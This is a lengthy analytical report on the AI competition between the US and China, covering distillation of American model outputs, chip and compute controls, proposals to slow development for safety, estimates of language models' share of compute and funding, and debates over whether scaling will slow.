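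Both figures come from the companies themselves and measure different things. Even if Anthropic's figure is right, a lot of data may still get out. Cutting the 180 million exchanges Anthropic reported in September by 90% would leave 18 million, slightly more than the total it disclosed in February. A 99% cut would leave 1.8 million. On Epoch AI's assumption of 10,000 tokens per exchange, that is about 18 billion tokens, more than four times what DeepSeek used in its R1 experiments. The remaining data would be less useful without the reasoning, but not negligible.

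ChinaTalk gives several reasons to doubt that the defences will hold:

- A grey market in China resells access to Claude through foreign proxies. Some sellers also offer their customers' prompts and the model's answers as training data.
- Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Models that learned from these reconstructions improved dramatically.
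- When a model writes software, it edits files and runs tests on the customer's own machine, so the customer sees each action. A Chinese laboratory can train on those actions and use the tests to check the results, without ever seeing the reasoning.

The defences should therefore work better for mathematics, where distillers mainly want the reasoning, than for coding, where China seems to have copied the most.

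Kyle Chan, who wrote the Brookings essay, told VOA that the two kinds of restriction would affect different stages of training. Losing American outputs would soon slow the updates that laboratories make between major releases, because those updates depend mostly on the later stages of training. Losing rented compute would hurt the first stage, when a laboratory trains a new flagship model from scratch. If he is right, the effect of the rental rule will appear mostly in the flagship models of 2027.

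### AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic expects America's lead in compute to compound through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. It reasons that the side with more compute can run more AI systems as researchers. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and its allies see a brief opportunity for America to secure its lead. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, regards recursive self-improvement as another step in normal development.

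There is still little direct evidence for the compounding. AI has helped laboratories write code and manage their chips for years, but Rhodium Group notes that models cannot yet build their successors without people, although they may soon be able to. The AI Futures Project's figures for the effect of many more researchers are modelled estimates. Chinese laboratories can also use AI in their research, and Anthropic complains that they use American models to do so.

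Faster research lengthens the lag in months only if it speeds up the leader more than the follower. If AI doubled the pace of progress on both sides, the lag would halve, because the follower would cover the same distance in half the time, although each month would then matter more. But if effective compute grew 13-fold a year in America and only 6.5-fold in China, the lag would increase by about three months every year. Nobody has yet measured such a difference, so it is a weak basis for a forecast, but over several years it would outweigh most of the other forces discussed here.

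### The forecasts and their conditions

| Forecaster | Expected gap | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 to 24 months by 2028 | Washington stops smuggling and rentals, and distillation falls sharply |
| Anthropic | A few months in 2028 | The loopholes stay open |
| AI Futures Project | 3 to 6 months through 2028, near zero by 2030 | Enforcement stays weak and China pools its chips |
| AI Futures Project | A strong American lead until 2035 or later | Washington enforces the controls on chips, and on the equipment to make them |
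| Tom's Hardware | Up to nine months, no date | Defences against distillation work |
| Elon Musk, June 2026 | A Chinese match for Fable in early 2027 | None given |

Chinese progress would have to slow very sharply for the lag to reach Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months by the end of 2028. The best Chinese models are now six months behind, about where the frontier was in June 2026. For the lag to reach 12 months, Chinese developers would have to take two years to make the progress that took the leaders 18 months. For it to reach 24 months, they would have to take two years to make the progress that took the leaders six months.

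Compute alone probably can't produce a lag in Anthropic's range, since even Rhodium Group's 12-to-one compute ratio implies a lag of only nine to 11 months. If Chinese labs also lost all of the 6.5 months that IFP attributes to distillation, the lag would be 16 to 18 months. The lower half of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible if the rental rule and the defences against distillation both work well. The upper end would require something more, such as a compounding advantage from automated research.

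The AI Futures Project's near-zero gap in 2030 is close to the result of Rhodium Group's three-to-one case. That outcome requires both weak American enforcement and rapid growth in Chinese chip production, and the November rule has made weak enforcement less likely.

Predictions of parity have a poor record. RAND expected Chinese models to match American ones before the end of 2025, but they didn't. Musk's prediction is more modest than it sounds, because a Chinese company that matched Fable in early 2027 would be level with a model more than six months old. Opinion also tends to follow the latest release. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, recorded just after Kimi K3 came out in July, Aqib Zakaria said America had seemed to be pulling away in the months before. Four months after the recording, no Chinese model ranked among the top ten on the Artificial Analysis index.

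The AI Futures Project comes closest to forecasting a Chinese lead after 2030, if the decisive advances in AI come that late. It expects large-scale Chinese chipmaking by the early 2030s, or by the late 2030s if America also controls the equipment and components that go into the chips. Opponents of tighter controls, such as Huang, argue that the controls make China self-sufficient sooner. Chan partly agrees. He expects the performance gap to widen in the near term, but thinks the move to Chinese chips could make the country's AI industry less vulnerable over time. Epoch AI found that America's controls on equipment don't cover most of the machines Huawei would need to bond its first two-layer chips.

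### If American developers slowed down on purpose

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that developers slow progress for the sake of safety. A common fear is that Chinese laboratories would carry on at the same speed and overtake American ones. ChinaTalk's December analysis concludes that America could slow down and keep more of its lead than most people think, because much of China's speed comes from following American models. 80,000 Hours makes a similar argument.

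ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down. The first is to restrict what laboratories use to make progress, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects America would lose a good part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it, because each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last.

The lag formula gives a rough estimate of how far that holds. If American laboratories gave up half their compute, the ratio between the leading American and Chinese laboratories would fall from 16:1 to 8:1, and the expected lead without distillation would fall from 13 months to about ten. Subtracting 6.5 months for distillation leaves about three. If the Americans gave up three-quarters, the expected lead would be 6.5 months, and distillation could cancel all of it. It probably would not quite do so, because a laboratory gains little by distilling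 a model only slightly better than its own.

A limit on automated research is riskier, because the United States would lose more of its lead each year the limit lasted. If American effective compute grew only fivefold a year while China's continued to grow 13-fold, a 16-to-one American advantage would disappear in just under three years. China might grow more slowly without new American models to learn from, but any rate above fivefold would still close the gap if the restriction lasted long enough.

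In ChinaTalk's second scenario, laboratories develop models at full speed but hold them back longer for safety tests. If American companies held every model for an extra six months, the effect would depend on how much Chinese developers learn from released models. If they rely on those models entirely, their own would also arrive six months later, so the public gap would stay the same and the internal gap, between the models inside the laboratories, would grow by six months. If they learn nothing from released models, they would continue as before and nearly draw level with the American models that customers can buy, while the internal gap would not change. According to ChinaTalk, the delay would probably preserve the internal gap and might widen it.

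Even so, the public gap matters to American companies, which would be selling older models against newer Chinese ones. ChinaTalk accepts that they would lose revenue, but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese laboratories. Delaying releases also would not stop Chinese companies from hiring researchers, reading papers or stealing secrets.

Others doubt that anyone would slow down at all. In Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, the Chinese industry analyst Ma Jihua says companies only want their competitors to slow down. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at Trivium China, thinks Beijing takes the risks of AI seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the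 problem. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin rejects the idea that China would race ahead if America slowed. Qian suspects that no lead would ever feel large enough to the Americans.

ChinaTalk's argument depends heavily on how much Chinese laboratories gain from following American ones. If most of their progress comes from their own training and methods, a slower America would lose ground faster than ChinaTalk expects. The new defences against distillation would lengthen the American lead and so leave more room to slow down. But if the defences have already cut Chinese laboratories off from American outputs, holding models back would slow those laboratories much less, so the 6.5 months attributed to distillation can't be credited to both the defences and holding models back.

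## What share of resources goes to language models

Language models probably take about half of the AI compute in use in both the West and China, though both estimates have wide margins. But in 2025, companies developing generative AI, which produces text, images or video, received 57% of private AI investment in the United States and 12% in China. Nobody keeps a single account of all these resources, so compute, company spending, venture funding and state plans each need their own estimate, and the percentage for one is a poor guide to the others.

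### Compute in the West

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading American developers used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The last column shows each figure as a share of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents then in operation worldwide.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
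| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.1 million | – | 38% |

The figure of 16 million H100-equivalents in service comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI assumes chips take three months to go into service. If they take six months, only 12 million were running, and the five developers' share rises to 51%. Epoch AI thinks the true share is probably under half.

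Much of the rest belongs to the same companies but does other work. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to customers and runs Gemini models for companies. Meta owned 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and outside analysts thought that in mid-2025 it split its chips about evenly between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for each user. Those systems now often use the transformer, the basic design of language models, but they predict clicks rather than the next word. Other chips generate video, run biology models, control robots or serve smaller developers' language models.

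The five developers' 38% of world compute is 43% of the compute outside China, which has a tenth of the total. To estimate the share for language models, we need to add the chips that cloud companies such as Microsoft use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which may add up to five points, and the compute of smaller developers. We also need to subtract the compute that DeepMind uses for biology and robotics. A reasonable guess for the West is about half. The share has probably risen since, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole.

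OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after using more of it for research in 2024. Epoch AI found that experiments took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The final training of finished models was a small part of the total.

### Compute in China

Nick Corvino's demand-side estimate for ChinaTalk is the only one for China that goes workload by workload. The table breaks down the 237,000 H100-equivalents he thinks services in China use. The last row is what remains after subtracting the workloads he describes separately.

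| Workload | H100-equivalents | Language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies using models through their own software | 50,000 | Mostly |
| Surveillance, military and industrial systems | 45,000 | Mostly not |
| Recommendations on Douyin, Taobao and similar platforms | 30,000 | No |
| Casual users, perhaps 300 million people | 1,000 | Yes |
| Regular chatbot users, foreign users, video generation, science and others | 111,000 | Partly |

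Corvino based the largest single item on American data. OpenAI disclosed that around 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens a year, and about 9,000 used more than ten billion. Together they used at least 290 trillion tokens a year, which would take about 41,000 H100-equivalents to process at 800,000 tokens an hour each. He then added other American providers, largely by intuition, which brought the American total to about 125,000 H100-equivalents, and assumed that Chinese companies use 40% as much. He thinks the Chinese figure could be anywhere from 20,000 to 70,000.

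Corvino estimates that training needs another 128,000 H100-equivalents. He started from the chip hours DeepSeek published for V3, raised them by half because he suspects Chinese laboratories of understating their compute, and scaled the result to cover five large companies, ten medium-sized laboratories and five state or military ones. His estimate also includes video models, image models and simulations for self-driving cars.

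His article does not give a share for language models, but his figures allow a rough one. He assumed that chips serving users work 55% of the time, so

language-model share = (language-model services ÷ 0.55 + language-model training) ÷ 558,000

If language models account for three-quarters of both the mixed row and training, their services take 134,000 and their training 96,000, for a share of 61%. The share falls to 28% if they account for none of the mixed row and half of training, and rises to 76% if they account for all of both.

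The figure for recommendations looks too low. Corvino assumes that a fifth of China's chips are working at any moment, so 30,000 busy H100-equivalents would mean about 150,000 installed. Meta alone probably had around a million installed for the same purpose. Meta has more users than any Chinese platform and far easier access to chips, and Corvino notes that much of China's recommendation work runs on specialised chips outside his count, but a sevenfold difference is still hard to explain. If recommendations took 100,000 busy H100-equivalents instead of 30,000, the language-model share would drop from 61% to about 50%.

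An objection from a ChinaTalk reader suggests, by contrast, that Corvino allows too little compute for language models. At his conversion rate, the 140 trillion tokens a day that Chinese models processed in March would require 7.3 million H100-equivalents, more than three times all the chips in China. The rate must therefore be far too low for many of those tokens. Small models generate text much faster, and chips process input faster than they generate output. But even if the chips handled ten times as many tokens an hour as Corvino assumes, language models would need three times as much compute as he allows for all services combined.

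These errors could be large in either direction, so 61% is a weak estimate. Still, the count gives no evidence that China devotes a smaller share of its chips to language models than the West does.

### What companies spend

Company accounts are less informative than chip counts because the large Chinese and Western technology companies report capital expenditure without saying how much of it is for language models.

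China Innovation Watch quotes a forecast by the market research company IDC that generative AI would account for 29.6% of spending on AI servers in 2025 and 37.7% in 2028. The forecast is out of date, and it missed too much of the boom to be a good guide to how companies divided the money. IDC expected the world to spend $222.7 billion on AI servers in 2028, but Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest more than three times that amount in 2026, much of it in servers.

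More is known about the laboratories' own spending. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter. Together, that is about an eighth of the four companies' planned investment. Language models' share of new purchases must be higher, because the laboratories mostly rent their compute. Rent spreads the price of a chip over several years, while capital expenditure records it all at once.

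### Venture funding

According to Stanford HAI, generative AI received $163.6 billion of the $285.9 billion in private AI investment in the United States in 2025, but only $1.48 billion of the $12.4 billion in China.

The Chinese percentage is a misleading measure of the country's effort. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent pay for their language models from company funds, and a hedge fund financed DeepSeek. None of this money counts as private investment in an AI start-up. A Chinese robot maker, by contrast, usually has to raise money from outside investors, so its funding appears in the data.

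Large funding rounds in 2026 have also changed the share that goes to language models. The table below compares funding for language-model developers with funding for other kinds of AI. Figures for embodied AI in China come from the data company ITjuzi, as reported in two Yicai articles, *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026) and *Embodied AI Financing Momentum Cools in Second Half* (2026). The sum for OpenAI and Anthropic comes from Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). DeepSeek's and Project Prometheus's rounds come from Finance.ua's *Мировые венчурные инвестиции достигли $227,4 млрд* (2026), and Moonshot's comes from UDN's *全球創投單季投資1,709億美元 AI資金從模型流向算力、能源* (2026). The world totals for 2025 come from Stanford HAI.

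| Recipient | Place | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | United States | $227 billion | January–September 2026 |
| DeepSeek and Moonshot | China | $10.9 billion | April–September 2026 |
| Embodied AI companies | China | $18.8 billion | January–September 2026 |
| Project Prometheus, AI for engineering and manufacturing | United States | $12 billion | April–June 2026 |
| Robotics | World | $7.8 billion | 2025 |
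| Autonomous vehicles | World | $7.9 billion | 2025 |
| Drug development and biotechnology | World | $15.4 billion | 2025 |

OpenAI and Anthropic received 46% of the $495.5 billion that investors put into AI worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. Their share was this high because of a few huge rounds. In the third quarter, OpenAI, Moonshot and Mistral together raised only about a sixth of AI funding, including $10 billion for OpenAI.

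In China, embodied AI has raised more than the two best-funded language-model start-ups. It raised 34.5 billion yuan in the first 100 days of 2026, while all Chinese AI start-ups raised just over 110 billion yuan in the first quarter (Hu, 2026, *China's Embodied AI Sector Sees Funding Surge*). Embodied AI therefore received roughly 31% of Chinese AI funding early in the year, though the two periods differ slightly and the figures come from different databases.

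Such comparisons are risky because the databases' totals differ widely. According to Hu, Chinese embodied AI companies raised 58.7 billion yuan (about $8 billion) in 2025, which is more than Stanford HAI's total for robotics worldwide. ITjuzi evidently counts more Chinese deals, uses a broader definition, or both. For the first half of 2026, Yicai reports 93.5 billion yuan, but TMTPost's *With 46 Billion Yuan Pouring into China's Embodied Intelligence Sector in YTD2026* (2026) gives about half as much. The lower number is close to Yicai's average for a quarter, so someone may have mixed up the periods.

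The boom in Chinese embodied AI investment has cooled since the summer. Companies raised 33.3 billion yuan in the third quarter, down from an average of 46.8 billion in each of the first two quarters. Investors told Yicai that valuations had risen faster than the technology had advanced and that fewer start-ups now seemed likely to win approval for a stock market listing. Yicai's *China’s Embodied AI Investment Cools in Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that only two of the 70 funding rounds since the start of October exceeded one billion yuan, compared with 25 in the first half of the year.

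American money for robots and industrial AI is spread over more categories. PitchBook, a financial data company, reported in its review of late 2025 that investment in industrial robotics had grown 70%. Makers of assembly and manufacturing robots raised $4.24 billion, and developers of robot software and AI raised $3.4 billion. Project Prometheus, the start-up co-founded by Jeff Bezos, then raised nearly as much in one round as the Chinese embodied AI sector did in half a year.

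### State plans and research

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, encourages work on multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied AI and "swarm intelligence" (in which many agents work together). It also tells officials to "explore pathways" to AGI and to promote general-purpose large models and industry-specific models in parallel. The quotations are from Qian's translation of the plan's main passage on AI, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*.

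Language models are therefore an important part of both the plan and the AI Plus programme. Chan (2026) told a committee of Congress in April that the programme also extends to drug discovery and government services. A hospital that uses a language model to summarise patients' records counts towards AI Plus as much as a factory with a new robot. Using AI in many industries is different from investing in many kinds of AI, although people often confuse the two.

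Neither document shows how much money each technology gets. In March 2025 the government announced a venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies, and Chan calls embodied AI one of its key targets. The fund's $138 billion is an upper limit for several industries over many years. The known payments are smaller and harder to add up. Yicai reports that the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund has bought stakes in the robot makers Galbot and Deep Robotics, and that investors backed by local governments, including Shenzhen's, have funded at least 12 companies in the field. Qian says local governments have also paid for training centres where hundreds of robots practise tasks under human control.

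The best estimate of money already spent, cited by Stanford HAI, covers only 2000 to 2023. In that period, Chinese government guidance funds put an estimated $912 billion into companies, including $184 billion into AI companies, or less than $8 billion a year. Most of that money was spent before the boom that followed ChatGPT, so it can hardly have gone to the current generation of language models. The estimate also doesn't show how much went to robots, cameras, chips or software.

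Qian thinks Beijing supports embodied AI mainly because of China's low birth rate and shrinking workforce, while many scientists see it as a route to AGI. Some state-backed laboratories describe their AGI research as AI Plus work to fit the official programme. Even if officials published budget labels, they would therefore be an uncertain guide to the share spent on language models. CSET's selection of Chinese research papers doesn't give a percentage either.

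### Robots and vehicles in use

China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, while the United States installed 34,200, according to The Next Web (2026). China accounted for 54% of the world total that year. Its factories had 567 robots for every 10,000 workers, more than twice as many as in 2020, and Chinese companies made 595,000 industrial robots in the first nine months of 2025, according to Caixin's *China’s Robotics Revenue Soars as Industry Races to Crack Embodied AI* (2025).

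These numbers measure automation more than AI. Most industrial robots repeat movements an engineer programmed, and many contain no learned model. But the numbers do show that China has the factories, suppliers and customers to use smarter robots once they work.

Humanoid robots are much rarer. Chan says Unitree, one of the largest makers, built over 5,000 in 2025. Most humanoids in China are used for entertainment, education and exhibitions, according to the founder of Noetix, another maker, quoted in People's Daily Online's *Money pours into China’s robotics sector as commercialization speeds up*.

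The two countries are closer in driverless cars. Chinese robotaxi companies such as WeRide, Pony.ai and Baidu's Apollo Go are expanding quickly in cities around the world, according to Brookings, but Chan regards Tesla and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, as the leaders in the technology.

Surveys find that ordinary companies in China and the West are about equally likely to use AI. In 2025, 88% of the organisations McKinsey surveyed in Greater China used AI in at least one part of their business, compared with 90% in North America, according to Stanford HAI. Such surveys count a single pilot project the same as heavy daily use. Corvino guesses that Chinese companies use only 40% as much language-model compute as American ones, which suggests that they use AI less heavily.

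### Where the line blurs

Most new models that control robots are built from language models. They are usually vision-language-action models, which developers make by taking a model already trained on text and images and training it further on recordings of robots at work. The resulting model takes a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and produces motor commands instead of words. The earlier training helps the robot understand the instruction and recognise the cup, while the recordings teach it how to grip.

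Alibaba, Ant Group, Spirit AI and X Square all develop models for robots. Qian quotes Zhipu's chief executive describing the order of work as building a brain that understands language and images, then giving it hands and feet. Spending on such a model can count as investment in either language models or robotics, depending on the definition.

Whether robot models count as language models can move large sums into or out of the language model total. Unitree planned to raise 4.2 billion yuan in its stock market listing, including 2.02 billion for robot models and 1.11 billion for robot bodies, according to Global Times' *Consumer-oriented embodied AI model developer secures 500 million yuan funding in China*. If all Chinese embodied AI companies divided their money as Unitree planned to, about $9 billion of the $18.8 billion they raised by September would go to models, and only slightly more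 than half of the $18.8 billion would clearly go to things other than language models.

Robot makers have a commercial reason to work on the AI that controls their robots. Falling prices leave them little profit on the hardware, a consultant says in Arab News' *China’s robot makers have mastered the moves*. The article also reports that American start-ups lead in some advanced robot AI. One of them, Generalist, says its latest model completed about 60% of simple tasks after watching a demonstration of three to 12 seconds. Investors may be less convinced of the value of this AI than robot makers are. Yicai found that fewer model developers were raising money in the fourth quarter, while makers of sensors and robot hands could still raise it.

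A stricter definition avoids some of the confusion. A robot model derived from a language model can reasonably be counted as embodied AI, because it still needs physical data that text can't supply and does not compete with Claude or Kimi. It does, however, depend on progress in language models.

### The claim that America backs only language models

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes American strategy as concentrated at the frontier and Chinese strategy as increasingly centred on "deployment at scale". In public debate, people often make a stronger claim, that America has bet everything on language models while China spreads its investment.

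| Numerator | Denominator | Share | Date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used by five American developers | World AI compute in operation | 38% (31–51%) | December 2025 | Medium |
| Language models in China, derived from ChinaTalk | Minimum Chinese compute for these workloads | 61% (28–76%) | Published April 2026 | Low |
| Generative AI | World spending on AI servers | 29.6% | Old forecast for 2025 | Low |
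| Generative AI companies | Private AI investment in the United States | 57% | 2025 | Medium |
| Generative AI companies | Private AI investment in China | 12% | 2025 | Low, omits companies' own funds |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | World AI funding | 46% | January–September 2026 | Medium |
| Embodied AI companies | Funding of Chinese AI start-ups | 31% | Early 2026 | Low, two databases |

The compute figures don't support the claim. At the end of 2025, more than eight million H100-equivalents of compute were operating outside China, not counting the five leading laboratories' share. Some of this compute ran smaller developers' language models, but the total was about four times all the compute inside China.

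Venture funding supports the claim better, because the American share for generative AI is much higher. But in dollars, American AI companies outside generative AI received about $122 billion in 2025, ten times what Stanford HAI records for all Chinese AI companies. Adding ITjuzi's full total for embodied AI and an average year of guidance-fund money would raise the Chinese total to only about $28 billion, even though some deals would be counted twice. America can invest very heavily in language models and still invest more than China in many other kinds of AI.

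The case that China's AI effort extends beyond language models is strongest in manufacturing. China installs nearly nine times as many industrial robots as the United States, its government has named embodied AI as a priority, and Chan thinks American robotics companies may struggle to match its scale of production. But Chinese investors are also moving towards language models. DeepSeek's $7.4 billion round in the second quarter of 2026 was five times the total private investment that Stanford HAI recorded for Chinese generative AI in 2025.

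## What could slow the scaling of language models

The leading developers' compute has been growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so its growth will probably slow before 2030. It is less clear whether each further doubling of compute will also improve models less, and test scores up to September 2026 show no sign of it. If compute grows more slowly in both China and the West, Chinese models will trail by more months, but the capability gap will stay the same. The gap will shrink if each doubling improves models less.

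### Money, power, memory and construction

Chipmakers are still adding capacity quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth appears to have slowed further in some data, but the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which was not yet included in the company's sales up to July.

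Money is the most obvious limit. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected world spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output or 3% of American GDP. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital expenditure by about 70% a year. If total spending is $1 trillion in 2027 and grows at that rate, it will reach $4.9 trillion in 2030, nearly 15% of America's present GDP. The biggest American spenders already invest slightly more cash than their operations generate, so they could sustain that growth only with far higher revenue or a great deal of outside capital.

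Power would become a problem at a similar point. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch calculates that 1.9 gigawatts could supply about 1.5 million average American homes. If OpenAI kept tripling its capacity every year, it would need about 154 gigawatts by the end of 2029, enough for some 120 million homes. The company doesn't plan to grow this fast. It forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and reaching 12 gigawatts would mean growing 2.5-fold a year. Its compute can grow faster than its power supply because newer chips perform more computation per watt.

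High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's production, but there is less sign that it is holding back the rest of the world. Epoch AI's index of how well chips run AI agents accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. By this measure, capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic speed alone grew 2.6-fold. But supply is tight, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

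Construction may slow the growth of the largest sites. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and Colossus 2 was due to raise the record to 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. Under the plans known in mid-2026, the next record would come in October 2027, when Google's Goodnight data centre should reach two million. Meta's Hyperion would follow with 3.7 million in January 2028, which means the record would double about every ten months after Colossus 2. Companies may have plans they haven't disclosed, but large building projects tend to finish late.

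### Taking chips from other uses

OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, much faster than chip production grew. It could do this because it started with a small share of the world's chips and took a larger one each year. If OpenAI's compute keeps growing fourfold and the world's grows 2.5-fold,

share after t years = starting share × (4 ÷ 2.5)^t

so the share rises 1.6 times a year. From about 10% at the end of 2025, it would reach 40% in three years.

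The calculation uses the growth of new capacity. The installed stock of chips grew faster, roughly tripling in 2025, because sales surged from 2023 onward. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will gradually slow to that rate. The table shows both cases, counting from the end of 2025.

| Developers | Share at the start | Share at the end | Years if world compute grows 2.5-fold | Years if it grows threefold |
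|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10% | 40% | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 18% | 80% | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Five leading American developers | 38% | 80% | 1.6 | 2.6 |

The five developers together would therefore reach their maximum share of the world's compute between mid-2027 and mid-2028, after which their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply. If their share was already 51% at the end of 2025, the top of the range for that date, they would reach the maximum in 2027.

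To keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, even allowing for cheaper chips. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. It expects progress to continue regardless, because even with constant spending, the stock of chips would keep growing for years and each new generation would be better than the last.

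The dates are rough because they rest on a trend from just two years of data, and only OpenAI has disclosed enough to measure its growth. If Google DeepMind and Meta grow more slowly, the room to grow will last longer. The 80% figure is also arbitrary, since Google and Meta need many of their chips to select posts and advertisements. High prices might lead chipmakers to expand faster than they have so far. Developers could also move chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI splits its compute roughly evenly between the two, so it could nearly double its research compute this way, but it could do so only once and would lose most of its revenue.

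### How slower compute growth would delay capability

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how long a slowdown in compute growth would delay more capable models. It measures capability by "time horizon", a metric from METR, a research group that tests AI agents. A model with a time horizon of two hours completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

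Their model has two parts. Time horizon depends on effective compute, and the efficiency of the algorithms depends in turn on the compute available for experiments. When compute grows more slowly, a developer therefore loses twice, through smaller training runs and through slower research. Time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, from which Whitfill and colleagues derive a simple rule:

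future growth of time horizon = past growth of time horizon × (future growth of compute ÷ past growth of compute)

Growth here means the logarithm of the yearly multiple. If compute growth falls from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, the second factor is ln(2.5) ÷ ln(4), or 0.66. A time horizon that had doubled every four months would then take six months to double.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, models would reach the point of completing half of all month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay in reaching 80% would be seven years. It is longer for harder goals because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

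As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because models in the same family share their algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, time horizon rose with training compute at about the same rate in both. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after adjusting for how developers balanced model size against training data. Two families are not much evidence, though, and the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

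The premise of constant growth is also doubtful. Epoch AI found that time horizons began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, and there was no matching jump in the growth of OpenAI's compute. A new training method can evidently speed up progress without extra compute growth. The faster trend also means the forecast dates are probably too late, even if the estimated delays are about right. Finally, the model assumes that AI researchers cannot speed up progress without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues state this assumption openly, but Anthropic's hopes for a compounding American lead partly depend on its being false.

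### Ord's case for diminishing returns

Even if compute keeps growing, the gains from it could shrink. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on the economics of scaling, argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that this is about to happen with reinforcement learning.

He starts with two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, as compute increases about 100-fold. When OpenAI let the finished model think for longer, the score rose from roughly 20% to 80%. When it used more reinforcement learning in training, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The results for OpenAI's next model, o3, fit this estimate. Its score rose from 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold.

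Developers got these gains with little extra compute because they had used so little reinforcement learning before. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, then a tenfold increase brings it to only 10%. But xAI's presentation of Grok 4 suggested that the company had used as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would then multiply the compute for the whole training run by 5.5, and another tenfold increase would multiply it by about nine.

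Ord estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. A developer in xAI's position could not scale it up that far. The remaining option is to have models generate more reasoning before answering, which developers have to pay for every time someone uses the model.

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses a chart by METR to estimate what AI agents cost per hour of human work replaced. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour. Grok 4 cost $0.40 at its cheapest and $13 near the limit of its ability, while o3 cost $350 on the longest tasks it could complete half the time. Ord concludes that METR's trend partly reflects spending that can't continue. He calls the evidence moderate because the chart covers few models and some of the OpenAI prices are METR's estimates.

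In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* of February 2026, Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought developers could still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that, because OpenAI had already paid for a much larger training run with GPT-4.5.

### The replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely from longer reasoning, which is expensive at first. But the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the FrontierMath problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about five million, and the cost had fallen by about two-thirds even though each token was more expensive. At the fastest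 rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it could cost $500 two years later. The fall may slow, because very small models seem to be more brittle than their test scores suggest.

Epoch AI also trusts the 10,000-fold figure less than Ord does, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes and the charts contain few data points. Better methods can also change the slope. In one study at a much smaller scale, an improved form of reinforcement learning gained more than twice as much from each multiple of compute as GRPO, the method DeepSeek made famous. OpenAI had little reason to look for such improvements while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of its costs.

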